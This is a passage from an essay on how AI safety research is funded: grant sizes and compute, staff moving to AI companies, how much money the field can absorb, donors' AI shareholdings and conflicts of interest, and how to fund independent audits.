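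Almost seven months passed between the launch and that announcement, whereas Anthropic has moved chips between teams in daily meetings. Slow decisions do little harm to a three-year project in mathematics, but they would make the same process useless for testing a model that a company plans to release next month. A funder of auditors therefore has to give them money before anyone knows which model they will audit.

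The fund planned a second round for the summer of 2026. A good way to judge the first round would be to follow the 60 funded teams and the best rejected teams for two years. If the rejected teams found money elsewhere and did equally well, the fund's selection would have added little.

### Grants don't come with models or many chips

The largest grant in the British scheme buys little compute by a company's standards. A team that spent all £1 million (about $1.3 million) on chips at $3 an hour could run about 50 for a year. The £5 million in cloud credits, divided equally among 60 projects, would give each team about four chips for a year. That is enough to train probes or to retrain a small model with a planted fault, but not to test whether a method still works on a model as large as those companies sell.

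Companies can make up some of the difference. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Amazon's cloud division and Anthropic would supply computing resources. But researchers auditing a company shouldn't depend on its computing credits, because it could decline to renew them. This is less of a risk for mathematical research, since the results rarely embarrass a particular developer.

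Money has even less effect on access to unreleased models, because a donor can't buy it unless the company agrees. Redwood already had its $36 million grant when it helped investigate the July 2026 accident at OpenAI, but the investigators couldn't query the main model involved. The main alternative is open-weight models, which researchers can inspect as deeply as they like, but the strongest of these are some months behind the companies' best models.

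### Staff who leave for the companies

Outside organisations also compete with the companies for people. METR offered salaries of up to $503,000 in the summer of 2026 and still couldn't fill its posts, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of an interview in Business Insider. Foundations lose staff to the companies too. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he was leaving the foundation after nearly seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models.

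Researchers who leave independent groups for AI companies still work on safety, and may have more influence on how the companies train their models. But they can no longer audit their new employer independently or publish their findings without permission. Donors may also be paying to train staff for some of the world's richest companies. If a foundation spends $200,000 a year on a new researcher who leaves for a company after two years, the company gets $400,000 of training for free.

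This may be acceptable when the field has few other ways to train people, but it is a poor result for a grant meant to build an independent team. For those grants, a funder can pay for five years instead of one, so that senior staff aren't looking for their next income. It can also let salaries rise towards what companies offer, since low pay is a false saving if the team keeps losing its best people.

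### How much money the field can use

A field's absorptive capacity is the amount of money it can spend well, given its people, ideas and equipment. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, said the organization could raise the money it needed, but a shortage of talented people was holding it back. METR had 35 staff and wanted to be many times larger. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said the foundation had too few people to assess technical grants. He also said that when it looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

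The about 740 applications that the Alignment Project turned down don't contradict this, because the rejection rate alone doesn't show how good they were. Many may have been weak or outside the scope, and some may have been excellent.

Far more money may be coming. Stan reported a projection by Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, that wealth from AI would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI both listed their shares. If 5% of that, or $2 billion a year, went to AI safety and the average grant were $600,000, as in the British scheme, funders would make more than 3,300 grants a year. Each of the 30 to 60 grantmakers in Hazell's estimate would have to approve one or two a week and read about 13 applications for each grant.

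They couldn't do that well, so they would probably write larger cheques to organisations they already knew, or leave the money in charitable accounts. Larger cheques would help METR only if it could find staff. Hazell wants more people to become grantmakers and says part of the work is finding founders and designing new projects. In *Building the Talent Market to Meet New Philanthropic Ambitions*, Sharp also discusses how funders with new AI wealth can increase the supply of people.

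Using AI to do research could increase the amount of funding the field can use well faster than training people can. An outside team could pay for many projects that cost as little as Anthropic's $18,000 supervision experiment, if it had people to choose the problems and judge the results. A funder with more money than good applicants should therefore spend first on training, experienced research leaders and its own staff, and increase its research grants as those people become available.

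### Donors who own AI shares

Much of the new money will come from people who got rich from the companies that safety researchers study. The $40 billion projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Anthropic listed in November 2026, but OpenAI hadn't by early December. Anthropic's listing gave its shares a public price and will make it easier for employees and early investors to sell them and donate the proceeds.

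In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if the companies crashed, meaning a drop of perhaps 80% in their value or revenue within two years. Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, wrote the questions in October, before the listing, and collected comments from about five people. One commenter reported that Claude put the chance of a crash at 10%, and would have guessed higher. These are rough guesses, but a 10% chance of losing most of the field's income is high enough to justify planning for it.

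Employees of AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation are clearly exposed to a crash in AI shares. Chen suspects that two longer-standing donors are too. They are Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main donor behind Coefficient, both of whom invested early in Anthropic. If they and the newer donors all hold AI shares, a researcher funded by four of them has less security than it seems.

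The next table takes an invented donor with $1 billion who gives away $100 million a year. It shows how long the money would last after AI shares fell by 80%, ignoring any later gains and assuming that the donor's other money kept its value:

| Part held in AI shares | Left after the crash | Years of grants |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200 million | 2 |
| 70% | $440 million | 4.4 |
| 40% | $680 million | 6.8 |

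Donors who sell early lose out if the shares keep rising. If the shares doubled, the donor who kept everything in them would have $2 billion, and the one who kept 40% would have $1.4 billion. But a research team can't easily use a sudden doubling of its grant, and it may close after a sudden cut. This is a reason to sell enough to cover several years of promised grants.

One of Chen's commenters suggested that a crash might not matter much because safety funding would be worth less, since AI progress would probably slow and researchers would have more time. This is partly right, but companies short of money would also cut their own safety teams, while their existing models stayed in use. A donor with cash could then hire experienced researchers who had been too expensive a year earlier. Whether progress slows also depends on the cause of the crash. If a government shut Anthropic down, a possibility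 Chen mentions, a rival might carry on at full speed.

Wealth from AI shares can also affect which research gets funded. Donors who made their money at Anthropic may prefer projects that fit the company's view of safety, and may be slow to fund people who want to stop the company. This can happen without anyone giving an order, because applicants can guess what donors like. A contributor to *The funding conversation we left unfinished* recalled talking to Sam Bankman-Fried, who had become a major donor through his cryptocurrency exchange FTX before it collapsed in 2022. Even after the collapse, the contributor was reluctant to insult him in case he became powerful again.

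Coefficient has promised some of the equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, which announced the pledge in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Safety grants don't depend on that money, which will buy mosquito nets, so the pledge reduces Coefficient's conflict of interest. It doesn't end the conflict, because Coefficient still has a reason to want the investments to do well.

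Public funders also have conflicts of interest. The Alignment Project's advisory board includes Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and Yoshua Bengio, whose non-profit LawZero received one of the first grants. Expert advisers without such ties would be hard to find in a field this small. A fund can publish the ties and keep advisers out of decisions about their own organisations.

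### Does outside money let companies spend less?

If donors pay for safety research that a company needs, the company can spend its own money on something else. Suppose a company plans to spend $10 million on tools for monitoring its agents, and a foundation then gives a university $4 million to develop similar ones. If the company cuts its own plan by $3 million, the grant has added only $1 million of research, and the other $3 million has in effect gone to the company.

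This is a good reason to refuse particular grants, but it explains little about the size of company budgets. The Alignment Project's whole first round would pay for about eight days of Anthropic's estimated safety compute. Even if Anthropic cut its own research by that amount, its yearly safety compute would fall by only 2 to 3%. Outside research can also lead companies to spend more, as the early donor-funded work on control may have done.

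Auditing is different because the source of the money affects whether anyone should believe the result. Redwood can risk displeasing OpenAI as long as Coefficient pays its staff. Companies could also fund independent audits if they paid into a common fund and a public body chose the auditors, much as Anthropic has proposed for evaluators. No company could then pick its auditor or cut off the auditor's income. Until a law sets up such an arrangement, donors and governments are the most practical source of independent funding.

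Donors have their own interests in these companies, so an auditor is safer with several donors than with one. If an audit of OpenAI were funded entirely by people who owned shares in Anthropic, OpenAI could reasonably ask whether they wanted a fair result. Long grants from a mix of public bodies and foundations without large AI holdings would make the audit harder to dismiss.

A funder can also make the company contribute. Before paying for an audit, it can ask the company to supply the model, the compute and a written promise that the auditors may publish. For research that would also help the company's products, the funder can ask what the company spent on similar work last year and, as a condition of the grant, require it to spend at least that much again.
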